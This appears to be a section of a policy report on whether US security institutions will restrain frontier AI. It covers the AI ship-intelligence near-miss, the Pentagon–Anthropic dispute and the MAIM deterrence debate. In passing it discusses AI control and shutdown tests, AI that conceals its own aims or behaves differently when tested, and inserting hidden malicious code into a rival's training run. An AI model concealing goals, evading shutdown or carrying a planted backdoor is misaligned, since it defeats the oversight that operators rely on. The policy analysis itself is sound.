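Nuclear launch is the military use of AI that governments have come closest to prohibiting outright. In late 2024, President Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the power to decide to start a nuclear war. According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, five years of unofficial talks convened by Brookings and Tsinghua University laid the groundwork.

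American policy had already moved that way. The Biden administration promised in its 2022 nuclear review to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress stated in the defense authorization act for 2025, the annual law that sets military policy, that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such a decision. Language from the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2026 would go further and bar AI from launch decisions.

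Trump's June memorandum complicates this record because it rescinded Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". That guidance had forbidden agencies to use AI to remove the human from nuclear decisions, so the prohibition is presumably gone too, unless the new memorandum's classified annex restores it. Nothing suggests that anyone rescinded the guidance to automate a nuclear launch.

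Nuclear launch is the best example of security institutions accepting a firm limit where a machine's mistake would be irreversible. But this limit was unusually easy to accept, because neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have wanted an AI to make the launch decision, and the promise gives up no capability they were counting on. Whatever happens to the Senate committee's language in the final defense act, it covers only one use of AI, so a developer could comply with it while training a model a hundred times larger.

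Keeping a person in charge of the decision also does not ensure that the person has accurate information. In 1983, when a Soviet warning system showed five American missiles on their way, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false, with little to go on besides his own doubts. Analysts who use AI to gather and summarize evidence could weaken the safeguard of human judgment even if no one automates a launch.

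### The report about a Chinese ship

The American military came close to a mistake of this sort in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes a report that circulated across the military and claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program.

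According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, which draws on CNN's reporting, an analyst at Special Operations Command had put information about the ship's manifest into a chatbot. The material mixed secret intercepts with public information. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which looked like any other.

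The U.S. military nearly boarded a Chinese ship because commanders believed a false report, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Boarding teams were getting ready and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely, found that AI had produced its central claim, and called off the operation. One of CNN's four sources said the episode "almost started a war", and another said similar false results had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies.

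In this case, unreliable AI led to a wasted operation and a serious risk of accidentally fighting a nuclear-armed state. Officers have every reason to want to avoid a repeat. But the incident happened because the chatbot answered a question wrongly and several people failed to check the answer, not because it escaped anyone's control. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, points out that it all happened under direct human supervision, and complains that politicians and the technology industry are too preoccupied with rogue AI to notice.

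The Pentagon has not disclosed what it changed afterwards. Neither it nor Special Operations Command Pacific, the source of the underlying intelligence, answered CNN's questions. Analysts and officials told CNN that no single set of guidelines governs how the military and the intelligence agencies use these tools, and some said that the rush to adopt AI was pushing analysts to produce reports faster.

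The clearest new rule from this period concerns software. On August 31, the department's chief information officer approved guidance that programmers must treat AI-written code as unverified and that a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* does not connect the guidance with the ship. The guidance is an example of the department's usual response to an unreliable tool, which is to keep using it and add a check.

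Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons sought a broader inquiry, asking inspectors general to investigate the near-miss and a strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting platform had reportedly used outdated geographical data. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, they accused the agencies of putting faster adoption ahead of effective governance. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reported that two House Democrats also cited the ship when they asked the White House for a briefing by November 11. All five lawmakers are Democrats, and none of these requests was for a limit on building more capable models.

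Meanwhile, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose January strategy had promised to give three million personnel access to leading AI models, announced a new four-star command for autonomous warfare around the start of October. According to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), the command is meant to fix a purchasing system that doesn't keep pace with technology.

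An officer could conclude from the ship case that analysts need better training. The dispute over a US strike on an Iranian elementary school gives this view some support. Critics blamed AI for the strike, but Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, found former officials and others who blamed people. The officer could also conclude that the military needs a newer model. The Maritime Executive notes that recent frontier models are less likely to make things up than older, cheaper chatbots. An institution that reaches this second conclusion would see unreliability as a reason to want faster AI progress.

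### Control by the military, and limits on it

"Control" can also mean that the military alone decides how it uses AI. The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over this early in 2026. Anthropic wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans, while Hegseth insisted that the military be free to use them for any purpose the Pentagon considered lawful. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, complained to Pirate Wires about "25 pages of terms and conditions".

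*AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contract with Anthropic and turned to OpenAI after Anthropic refused to give way. Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, Hegseth tried to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

Anthropic wanted to limit what the military could do with a model, and the Pentagon did not want a supplier to have a veto. Senior officials still said that unmanned weapons would always remain under human oversight, according to The Nation (2026). Neither position would have slowed work on the next Claude model.

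The June memorandum made the Pentagon's view official policy. Agencies must use contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The military doesn't want a supplier to be able to switch off a weapon in wartime. But if a model began to act against its operators' intentions, its developer might be the first to notice and the best able to stop it. The rule therefore gives the government more control over the company but removes one way to shut the system down.

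### Why rules on use leave development alone

The rules described so far bind the armed forces as users of AI, so a company whose model failed every Pentagon test could still keep training it, sell it to banks and hospitals, and start on a larger one. The danger may also arise before a commander has any say. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a developer's own testing, when no military purchase was involved.

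A military that worries about controlling the systems it does buy can fund research to make them more controllable, as the memorandum directs agencies to do. Such research might reduce the danger for everybody, and a supporter of restraint could welcome it. But it also makes a limit harder to win politically, because officials who believe that a few more years of research will make a system controllable have a reason to keep building in the meantime.

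The military's need for control also conflicts with its need for autonomy. Autonomy is most valuable when an enemy has jammed the radio link, which is also when a human can't send an order to stop. An emergency channel for halting a drone gives the enemy something to attack. Engineers can reduce this problem with preset limits on time and area, as Directive 3000.09 requires, but a commander facing a well-equipped opponent may accept less control in return for a weapon that keeps working.

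Commanders have to weigh the risks of using an unreliable system against the chance of losing without it. Armies in the First World War used poison gas even though the wind could blow it back over their own trenches. An institution may tolerate a good deal of unpredictability when it thinks the enemy will use the same weapon.

A defender of the argument can reply that these trade-offs make sense only for partial failures. Staff can plan around a drone that misses its target one time in fifty. An AI that pursues its own aims and conceals them is more like a traitor in the headquarters, and no army would accept even a small number of traitors. This is a good reply, but it depends on officers believing that frontier systems could fail in that way, when the failure they have actually experienced is a chatbot that was wrong about a ship.

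### What would connect the two

A Pentagon purchasing standard could restrain frontier AI development if no frontier model could meet it and it affected more than the Pentagon's own orders.

Such a standard would have to apply to the underlying model, whatever the application. It might require a developer to show that the model accepts shutdown in every tested condition, that its behavior stays the same when it can tell it is being tested, and that examiners can detect deception. If no developer could produce convincing evidence, the department would buy only older or narrower systems until one did.

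Some means of enforcing controllability already exist. The White House gave the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until October 3, to submit standardized methods for testing AI. It also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, one of which is that AI must be controllable. That order also covers subcontractors. Legal commentators writing on Mondaq expect the policies to become contract requirements.

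Losing the Pentagon as a customer would not by itself stop a frontier developer. In 2025 the department awarded four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each, a small sum compared with their commercial income. A Pentagon standard would have more effect if defense contractors could not use a model that failed it anywhere in their business. It would have far more effect if Congress made passing the Pentagon's test a condition for training a larger model, because a rule about military equipment would then restrain AI development itself.

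The officials who write the tests are unlikely to set such a strict standard, given their orders. The memorandum defines controllability so loosely that a company could claim to meet the definition with monitoring software and a way to roll back an update. Agency heads may also grant waivers of up to a year for "operational imperatives". A test that excluded every frontier model would halt the rapid supply of these models that the memorandum requires.

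Dependence also makes refusal harder. Trump launched a major air attack on Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools within hours of declaring that the government would stop using them, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026). If the armed forces couldn't drop one supplier on the president's order, they would struggle to drop them all because of a failed test. The case that the military's need for control can produce restraint would be stronger if the Pentagon turned down a frontier model it badly wanted because the developer couldn't show that the model would obey. In the 2026 dispute, the Pentagon instead pushed out a developer for asking for more limits.

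## The case from deterrence between rival states

A government with no interest in AI safety might still slow its AI development if it expected a rival to wreck its data centers. This is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group, and Wang ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, at the time.

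The deterrence argument starts with the danger that one country's AI project poses to a rival. Suppose the United States is close to building superintelligence. If the project succeeds, Washington might gain weapons that China can't match, perhaps including a way to disable China's nuclear forces. If the Americans lose control of the system, it could threaten China as well as the United States. Both outcomes endanger the Chinese state, so leaders in Beijing have a reason to stop the project without knowing which one to expect. American leaders have the same reason to stop a Chinese project.

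Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that states will sabotage any project that looks likely to give a rival lasting dominance. Since every government can foresee this, none should dare to start one. This restraint comes from fear of attack, so it doesn't require officials to worry about safety. A general who considers runaway AI a fantasy could still advise a president to slow down because a rival would destroy the data centers.

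The threat of attacking data centers is older than MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data center, as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out. In his plan, governments would agree on a limit before enforcing it, whereas under MAIM the threats come first and an agreement may or may not follow.

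The proposal combines a prediction with a recommendation. Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that they expected MAIM to become the "default regime" as countries recognized the danger. They also want governments to preserve it. Delaney's review of the debate about artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, treats these as separate claims. If the prediction is right, restraint could come about whether or not any agency favored it. Security institutions would have to do more to follow the recommendation, because they would have to protect a balance that leaves their own country's AI industry open to attack.

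### Spying, sabotage and missiles

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a ladder of escalation that starts with espionage and covert interference with a rival's training runs. If these fail, the attacker can turn to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centers, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. The rival has several chances to back down before any physical strike, and the attacker can find out whether milder methods are enough.

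Delaney's version of the ladder includes assassinating leading researchers. Its most severe step is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, which would destroy electronics across the United States. He thinks China would be much less likely to use the severe methods than the mild ones.

The paper also proposes ways to keep this from becoming a war. Governments would tell one another which projects they considered intolerable and how they might respond. Companies would build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Inspections would eventually help rivals avoid destroying a data center that was only running consumer services. States would avoid fortifying their AI projects so heavily that rivals took it as preparation for a bid for dominance.

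Security agencies normally close weaknesses, so they would find it hard to deliberately leave their country's AI projects, some of its most valuable technology, vulnerable. Delaney concludes that anyone who favors MAIM should not want American AI companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity. Rivals need to see what the companies are doing, and a rival that can hack a data center has less reason to bomb it.

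Rivals would mainly try to prevent an "intelligence recursion". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, define this as fully autonomous AI research and development, as opposed to today's AI-assisted research. Thousands of AI systems might design their successors with hardly any human oversight. This could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, and it is also a plausible way to lose control of the systems. A ban on intelligence recursion would count as development restraint, though a milder kind than a general cap or a halt, because companies could keep building better models by slower methods.

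### What it takes to deter a state

MIRI derives seven conditions for successful deterrence from earlier research. A state must be unable to take the forbidden action without crossing the red line, and its rival must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The rival's ability and will to attack must both be credible. The threatened harm must outweigh the potential gain, and the state's leaders must pay attention to costs and benefits.

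Deterrence also requires assurance, because a state gains little by holding back if its rivals would attack or overtake it anyway.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how demanding these conditions are in combination. Let V be the value that a state places on winning the race, C the harm that sabotage would do to it, and q the chance that a rival launches sabotage in time and the sabotage works. Holding back counts as zero. The state gains by racing if

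(1 − q)V − qC > 0.

Suppose the rival has a 0.6 chance of detecting the project, a 0.5 chance of being willing to attack if it does, and a 0.7 chance of succeeding in time if it attacks. The chance that sabotage stops the project, q, is the product of these, 0.21. If the state gains V = 10 when the project succeeds and loses C = 5 when sabotage stops it, racing has an expected value of 0.79 × 10 − 0.21 × 5, or 6.85, so the state races.

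Rearranging the inequality shows that deterrence works only when q is greater than V/(V + C). With these numbers the threshold is 10/15, or about 0.67. The table shows what happens when one or two of the three chances are set to 1.

| What becomes certain | q | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.21 | No |
| Success | 0.30 | No |
| Detection | 0.35 | No |
| Willingness | 0.42 | No |
| Detection and success | 0.50 | No |
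| Willingness and success | 0.60 | No |
| Detection and willingness | 0.70 | Yes, barely |

In this example, improving only one of the three factors is not enough. If the rival improved all three equally, each would have to reach about 0.88. The rival could instead threaten more harm, but it would have to raise C from 5 to about 38, which probably means attacking much more than data centers.

A bigger prize makes deterrence even harder. If V were 100, q would have to exceed 0.95. Leaders who expect superintelligence to bring permanent security or limitless wealth might therefore accept almost any risk of sabotage. This is a serious problem for MAIM, because the same prize is supposed to explain why rivals would go to such lengths to stop the project.

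MAIM can deter leaders who have no concern for safety, but it works much more easily on leaders who fear losing control. Suppose the leaders think that a project that escapes sabotage still has a 30 percent chance of ending in loss of control, an outcome they value at −20. V then falls from 10 to 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, which is 1. They would still race if nobody threatened them, since 1 is more than zero. But deterrence now needs q to exceed only about 0.17, so the weak threat in the example, at 0.21, is enough.

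The model leaves out much, including how rivals respond to one another. RAND has published a fuller mathematical model of a similar choice, in which a state weighs the benefits of reaching human-level AI first against the risks of accelerating. The simple version still helps show where the objections to MAIM apply.

### Whether rivals could see the danger coming

The threat of sabotage can't deter a state that expects its project to go unnoticed. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the MAIM paper relies too heavily on chips, computing power and data centers as signs of progress. Better algorithms or training methods can produce a leap on modest hardware. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost considerably less to develop than American frontier models, and senior officials from both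 the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

Analysts could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. In Arnold's example, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing to superintelligence, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States then sabotages a harmless project and provokes retaliation. In the opposite case, analysts miss a powerful new model design, and China gets superintelligence first.

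Arnold also thinks China may find it easier to monitor American AI projects than the United States finds it to monitor Chinese ones. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, and their security is poor. Chinese companies have close ties to a government that faces few restrictions on domestic surveillance, though many of them publish their models, which helps outsiders track their progress. If China does have this advantage, the United States faces the greater threat of sabotage. American security officials who noticed this would probably ask for more secrecy before they asked for restraint.

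Espionage can itself raise tensions. Spies who can follow a rival's progress closely may also be able to steal its research, which their own country could use to catch up. Each country would try to hide its work and might spread false information about how far behind it was.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also point out that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. Arnold is less confident, since some writers have imagined a takeoff lasting hours or days. According to Delaney, China may be caught off guard if progress is too fast, and the United States may never gain a decisive lead if it is too slow, but a period of months to years would probably give China both a reason and an opportunity to act.

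Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM didn't create the intelligence problem, but that doesn't show that MAIM would produce restraint. MAIM gives a state a reason to stop only if stopping makes an attack less likely, and a rival with bad intelligence may attack a state that has stopped.

### Where the red line would be

The nuclear comparison is weakest on whether states can tell when a rival has crossed a threshold. A nuclear attack is a distinct event that warning systems are built to detect. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists the difficulty of observing thresholds among the first and most obvious limits to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that a country can approach superintelligence by "salami slicing", taking steps so small that none seems to justify an attack.

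Automated research is likely to arrive gradually. AI systems might do a tenth of a company's research, then a third, then most of it. A rival state would have to decide which increase justified going to war.

MIRI gives further reasons why the proposed line is hard to monitor. A model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too, so a company could approach the line without aiming for it. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a finished model can become much more capable with new tools or further training. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge all this from a distance. If it waited until a country had already put automated researchers to work, it would have very little time left to respond.

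Inspections could help, but MIRI finds the argument for them circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. That threat depends on knowing when a rival has gone far enough to trigger sabotage, which may be impossible without inspections. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI until its rival admitted inspectors, but most governments would regard that as blackmail.

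Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have indicated that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nobody knows precisely how destructive is sufficient, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. Early, limited sabotage could also show a rival that it had gone too far. Delaney offers a similar example from Europe, where Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its drones would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but the uncertainty still makes Russia more careful.

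Their examples show that vague threats can work. But blacking out a power grid is a single act that the attacker knows it is committing. A government that lets its companies automate a little more research each month may never think it has reached the point its rival had in mind.

MIRI would solve the problem by moving the line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Satellites and spies can find a chip factory more easily than they can judge a model's ability to do research. But this restraint would be far stricter, because rivals would be trying to prevent advanced AI development altogether. Security institutions would have to accept something close to a halt to get the version of MAIM that is easiest to monitor, since the version that permits the most development is also the hardest to monitor.

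### Whether anyone would attack

Many states would hesitate to bomb a nuclear power's computers. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments see training an AI model as normal and legitimate but a missile attack on a data center as an outrage. The target could also threaten to retaliate. The first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might risk nuclear war even by hacking an American AI project.

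Hendrycks and Khoja use American threats against cyberattackers as evidence that ambiguous deterrence works. But if those threats work, they also discourage the cyberattacks on which MAIM relies.

History also gives some reason for doubt. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet bomb program. In the early 1960s American officials considered a strike on China's nuclear facilities, but the United States did not carry one out, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Both countries were hostile and were acquiring weapons that could destroy American cities. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

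Hendrycks and Khoja point out that ideas about legitimate force change. Mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed itself, would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that the early steps require no great change in attitude, because intelligence services already spy on rivals' technology and military hackers already prepare to disrupt it.

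States would plausibly take these early steps, since spying and hacking are routine and a government that feared an American breakthrough would surely do more of both. It is much less certain that rivals would escalate far enough to stop a determined project. Delaney estimates that if China already expected American superintelligence to leave it powerless, there is about a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI development by at least six months.

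Persuasion could raise that willingness, but it might also make officials more eager to win the race. If they become convinced that superintelligence brings world domination, they will be more willing to sabotage a rival's project and will also want more strongly to win, so q and V rise together in the worked example. If they become convinced that superintelligence is likely to escape control, they have a reason to sabotage the rival's project and less desire to complete their own. MAIM's supporters therefore have a practical reason to talk about loss of control, even though their argument doesn't depend on it.

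### Whether sabotage would work in time

Hendrycks and Khoja consider AI development very vulnerable at present. A frontier data center contains billions of dollars of hardware, and its size and heat make it hard to build underground. Security at most laboratories is lax. The best chips depend on fragile supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years.

MIRI is more skeptical about what an attack would achieve. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice interference and can return to a saved version. The computer worm Stuxnet, the best-known example of software destroying industrial equipment, probably affected only about 11 percent of the Iranian uranium centrifuges it could have reached. Hackers would face many kinds of AI hardware under different owners, any of whom could protect a data center by switching off the power. In the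 war games that MIRI's essay describes, the United States and China frequently sabotaged each other, but AI progress only slowed. MIRI acknowledges that this is a small sample.

RAND's Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr also objected in 2025 that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, a view Mazarr repeats in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The three also questioned whether the threat of such attacks would deter anyone, even if the attacks would work. They reasoned that a state loses its program whether it gives it up or has it destroyed, so its leaders may as well try.

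In the worked example, that argument reduces C to zero, so the state gains by racing at any q below 1. The argument is strong if sabotage destroys only what the state would have given up through restraint. Real attacks would probably do more damage, because an attacker might destroy equipment that the state wanted for ordinary business, and an exchange of attacks could spread to other targets.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even without stopping every project if it slowed a rival down, made some methods too risky, and forced the rival to spend money on protection instead of research. They also argue that a state that ignored all warnings and fortified its data centers would reveal its intentions. But a rival would struggle to tell prudent protection from preparation for a race. Companies with no plan to dominate anyone still have good reasons to improve security, since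 criminals and spies want their models.

Delaney mentions a subtler method that might work better than destruction. China could insert hidden malicious code into an American training run, or simply claim to have done so. The Pentagon could not safely use a model that might obey an enemy in wartime. The military's need for controllable systems would strengthen deterrence, because sabotage could make the model useless to the people who most wanted it. But the Pentagon might respond by building the next model in greater secrecy.

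Theft is another alternative to sabotage for China. If it could steal the weights of each leading American model, it might never fall far enough behind to need an attack. One commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests counting such theft as a form of MAIM, because it narrows the gap between rivals. But theft doesn't restrain development, and it gives a second country the same dangerous system.

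### Whether a state that stops would be safe

During the Cold War each superpower expected to be able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which made attacking first pointless. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses this logic because it requires states to be permanently ready to attack first, on evidence that will usually be ambiguous. He and his RAND colleagues warned in 2025 of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

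Arnold describes how the balance might collapse. Leaders in one country think the other side suspects them of being close to superintelligence and will soon attack, so they decide to attack first. The other side can reason the same way and has the same incentive. This could start even if neither country is anywhere near superintelligence.

In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth likens the AI race to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. He draws on the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling's idea of a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which neither side intends a catastrophe but each puts pressure on the other by making one more likely. Restraint is possible, since both drivers are safe if both swerve, but each has a reason to wait for the other to swerve first.

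The worked example assumed that a state could hold back without losing anything. Suppose instead that a state that holds back has a 30 percent chance of falling under a rival's domination, an outcome it values at −10. Holding back is now worth −3 instead of zero, and q must exceed about 0.87 to deter the state. Promising safety to a state that holds back can therefore matter as much as making a better threat.

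Such promises would be hard to believe. Delaney considers whether the United States could assure China that it would never use superintelligence to overthrow the Chinese government. Once the United States had an overwhelming advantage, nobody could force it to keep that promise. He suggests that American developers could train their systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same safeguard, but he doubts that Washington would accept such a strict constraint.

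A balance between two countries would also leave out the others. Russia has a nuclear arsenal and a weak AI industry, so it has little hope of catching up and might gain the most from sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that such a country might prefer a preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their models. Even if the United States and China agreed to hold back at the same level, Russia might find that level intolerable.

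Proponents respond to the charge of instability by arguing that the alternative is worse. States that see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to their survival will consider violence whether or not the strategy has a name. Communication, agreed steps and inspections would at least make that violence less likely, and countries that faced credible threats would have a reason to negotiate. A later section covers the difficulties of verifying such a bargain.

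This answer is persuasive when the alternative is a secretive race between frightened governments. It is weaker as an argument that security institutions will favor restraint, because making their own AI projects harder to attack would suit them better.

Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then carry out serious sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance that the threat of sabotage would slow American AI development considerably. The individual figures are personal judgments, but they are a good reason not to treat MAIM as inevitable. Still, a 25 percent chance is high enough that any sensible defense ministry would take it into account.

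### Deterrence that doesn't slow anyone down

RAND's researchers have developed the alternative furthest. Under Mazarr's version, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather better intelligence, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and disperse and harden its AI infrastructure. Above all, it would prepare the rest of society for attacks and accidents involving AI.

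Mazarr does not rely on threats of sabotage because he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. An AI might design a new material in an afternoon, but producing it in quantity would still take years. If he is right, no country will face a single moment when it must attack or submit. Winning would also bring a smaller advantage, so rivals would have less reason to sabotage the leading country.

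*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes restraint between states but almost none on AI development. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly human-level AI.) Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. They say their strategy is neither a plan to win the race nor a way to restrict the pace of progress.

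Mueller and Mazarr were among MAIM's early critics, so their proposals are some evidence of how security experts respond to the deterrence argument. They accept that a race could cause a war and recommend making the country better able to withstand one. Experts responded to the danger of rogue AI in much the same way, with plans for monitoring and emergency teams.

Resilience could even weaken the pressure to hold back. Dispersed and hardened data centers are harder to sabotage, which lowers q for any country that decides to race. This protection also gives the country's leaders less reason to attack first out of fear. A government could reasonably decide that avoiding a war matters more than preserving that pressure, but it would then need some other reason to limit AI.

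*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) also relies on the threat of punishment, but the punishment would come after the race. Governments would publicly agree that anyone who went ahead and built superintelligence should lose more than they gained. A state with superintelligence might be too powerful for others to punish, so Manheim suggests that the future AI itself could treat the agreement as guidance on how to remedy the wrong involved in creating it. If leaders believed this, winning the race would no longer be attractive, and nobody would need to bomb a data center to prevent it. But the AI would have to uphold the agreement against the government that built it, and that government would have every reason to train the AI to be loyal to it instead.

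### The idea in 2026

No government is known to have adopted MAIM as policy. Mazarr wrote that neither the United States nor China seemed to think in those terms. American officials and AI leaders assumed they were ahead and could stay there. Most accounts of Chinese official thinking described a gradual competition in which using AI mattered as much as having the best model. Few people in either government, on this account, expected the sudden defeat that would justify sabotage.

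President Trump's statements fit that description. According to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, an opinion piece hostile to Trump, a reporter asked him on September 13, 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down, and he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that "Whoever wins AI wins". The article also cites a November 2025 executive order that compared the American AI effort with the Manhattan Project. A government worried about provoking sabotage would be unlikely to advertise its ambitions this way.

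Public statements are imperfect evidence, because governments don't announce covert sabotage and may not admit to giving in to threats. Delaney suggests that the United States could slow down under Chinese pressure and say it was doing so for safety. The location and defenses of data centers would be harder to disguise. A government that had accepted MAIM would encourage companies to build them in remote places and avoid making them impenetrable, but the June 2026 memorandum told American agencies to guard them.

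## Two cases that security institutions will not favor restraint

Officials can accept that AI is dangerous and still conclude that their country is safest if it leads in developing it. They might also take control of the technology themselves, in which case companies would lose some of their freedom but development would continue in secret. In either case, security institutions would not support restraint on development, even if they came to fear losing control of AI.

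### The case for being first

The Department of War (2026) made the argument in an AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent to senior leaders on January 9. Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth told them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

That sentence is about how quickly the armed forces adopt AI. Hegseth did not discuss how quickly companies should train more capable models, and he did not define "imperfect alignment", which could mean a chatbot that misreads instructions or a system that pursues its own aims. But a department that accepts imperfectly aligned systems in its own operations is unlikely to ask companies to delay the next model because of alignment.

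The rest of the strategy puts the ranking into practice. Hegseth wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law. He told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. The metrics he ordered cover the speed of deployment, how much staff use AI, its effect on missions and the "objectivity" of models, but not whether operators can stop a system that misbehaves.

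A department could sensibly accept such a risk if it could measure it. An article in War on the Rocks argues that no Pentagon office can independently evaluate generative AI on the scale required. It also says that Hegseth cut the operational testing office's staff roughly in half in May 2025. If that is right, Hegseth weighed a danger that his department tracks every month against one that it can barely measure.

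Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, has applied the same reasoning to the AI frontier. "The risk of not being first is high," he told The Wall Street Journal, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). He said falling behind would increase known and unknown risks, "particularly from our adversaries", and that whoever led would be better placed to deal with them.

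A few days earlier, Clayton had called AI a "national security issue" on CNBC and rejected a pause because other countries would keep building. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* quotes him as saying, "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy." Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he compared the government's task to its role in the early days of flight, when it promoted aviation and safety together. But aviation regulators approve an aircraft design before it carries passengers and can ground it afterwards, whereas the existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws that Clayton pointed to for AI mostly apply after a product has hurt someone.

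Clayton's claim that the leader can manage the risks better has some merit. A country with a year's lead can spend part of that year on testing, and its engineers will usually see new dangers before anyone else does. But a lead makes a country safer this way only if its government is willing to use some of it up, and officials who think every delay helps China will never find a good time to do that.

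By mid-October Clayton's position was "We have to lead and lead responsibly". Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race* reported that he also named Russia, Iran and North Korea as competitors. A longer list of rivals makes it harder for any agreement with Beijing alone to satisfy him.

Air Force Secretary Troy Meink described AI as a race the United States must not lose. He thought winning it was probably among the country's most important military and economic tasks, according to Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* (2026), citing Politico. In the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, he wrote that carrying it out was "essential to maintaining the air and space dominance our nation expects and deserves".

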